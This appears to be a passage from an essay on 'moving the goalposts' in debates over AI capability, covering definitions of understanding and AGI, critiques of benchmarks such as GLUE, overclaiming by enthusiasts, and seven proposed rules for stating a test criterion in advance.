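Pinker thought the engineering question was badly posed because he considers "general intelligence" meaningless. Aaronson replied that a machine that thought like Einstein, but a thousand times faster, would plainly count as superintelligent, so whether anyone can build one is a factual question. He expected to know much more by the end of the decade, including whether models could reject absurd premises and produce original proofs. The question about proofs now has an answer, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof contains 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

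Other disputes depend on how people define a word. Bowman discusses an influential argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. The conclusion follows if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it, but we can't use it to predict how well the system will translate or answer questions. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* similarly defines deep understanding as human-like. People who hold such views aren't moving the goalposts if they keep them after a model passes a test. Their claim never depended on scores, so they also shouldn't cite a model's failures as support.

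Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. They suspected that very large models might find statistical patterns in any test, and so score nearly perfectly without human-like understanding. If that were true of every test, a model would be about as likely to pass without understanding as with it, and no score could show whether it understood. Researchers would have to study how the models reach their answers. Mitchell and Krakauer recognized this problem, and asked whether it would still make sense to call such patterns shortcuts.

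Millière and Rathkopf would judge a method by how well it generalises. By that standard, a model that has learned a general procedure for adding can add, even if no human adds that way, but one that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, go further and propose that models build their own form of understanding from text. Their proposal avoids arguing over whether models resemble people, but it won't make the dispute easier to settle unless someone specifies what a model with that understanding should be able to do.

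Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any benchmark could measure general ability. They compare benchmarks that claim to do so to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was supposed to measure general language understanding, but they argue that developers of such benchmarks choose tasks for convenience, without a theory of the ability. If they are right, GLUE scores can't show whether a system has general understanding, so a critic may reject a high score as proof of it without moving the goalposts.

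This criticism has grown. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reviews about 110 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from the last two years of that period. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions whether any fixed set of tasks can reliably represent intelligence. Narrower claims avoid much of the problem, since a few hundred new questions can show how often a model overlooks a practical detail even if they can't show whether it is intelligent.

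### Goalposts moved nearer

Enthusiasts move goalposts too, usually by announcing that a modest result meets an ambitious standard. Bowman cites a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation, far more than its results supported. Alexander did the same on a small scale when he spoke of "mastery" in an image bet. A model that was right once in fifteen tries had an even chance of winning that bet. If a model that had mastered the task was certain to win, the win alone should have raised someone's confidence in its mastery from 50% to 67%.

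In a similar case, Marcus complained that many people on social media thought AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis alone, when Alpöge had guided the work for months. He is right that this guidance matters to anyone claiming that AI can do such research without help. He also argued that an AGI wouldn't have needed a human guide, but this argument is weaker because human mathematicians also depend on one another.

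In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus accuses others of diluting the term AGI. He cites a 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and argues that more recent usage requires less. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observes that today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Because there are so many definitions, anyone can choose one after seeing the results.

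### Stating a criterion in advance

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes that a definition of AGI should let independent, competent evaluators decide whether a system meets it, and should resist capture by people with a stake in the verdict. The same standard is useful for smaller claims. These rules would prevent most of the disputes above:

1. Say what the claim is about: particular questions, reliability, human-like thinking or what engineers will be able to build.
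2. Describe the system that counts. Marcus objected that "deep learning based", in one of Alexander's forecasts, could include a hybrid with a dozen other mechanisms. Say whether tools and human guidance are allowed, and choose a system that somebody is likely to build.
3. Fix how people will write the questions, how many there will be and how many tries each model gets. Test people under the same conditions.
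4. Set the passing score, and write down how likely a pass would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If the two figures are close, find another test.
5. Appoint a judge who has nothing to gain from the result.
6. When reporting a failure, follow Bowman's rule: say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.
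7. When a model passes, say so before criticising the test or proposing another.

Marcus and a critic could apply these rules to practical reasoning today. They might ask ten people who have not seen any model's answers to write 300 everyday planning questions in December 2027. The best public model and a group of adults would each answer every question once, without help, and a neutral panel would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the model did at least as well as the average adult, Marcus would concede that its practical reasoning was no longer below human level, even if he later found a new mistake.
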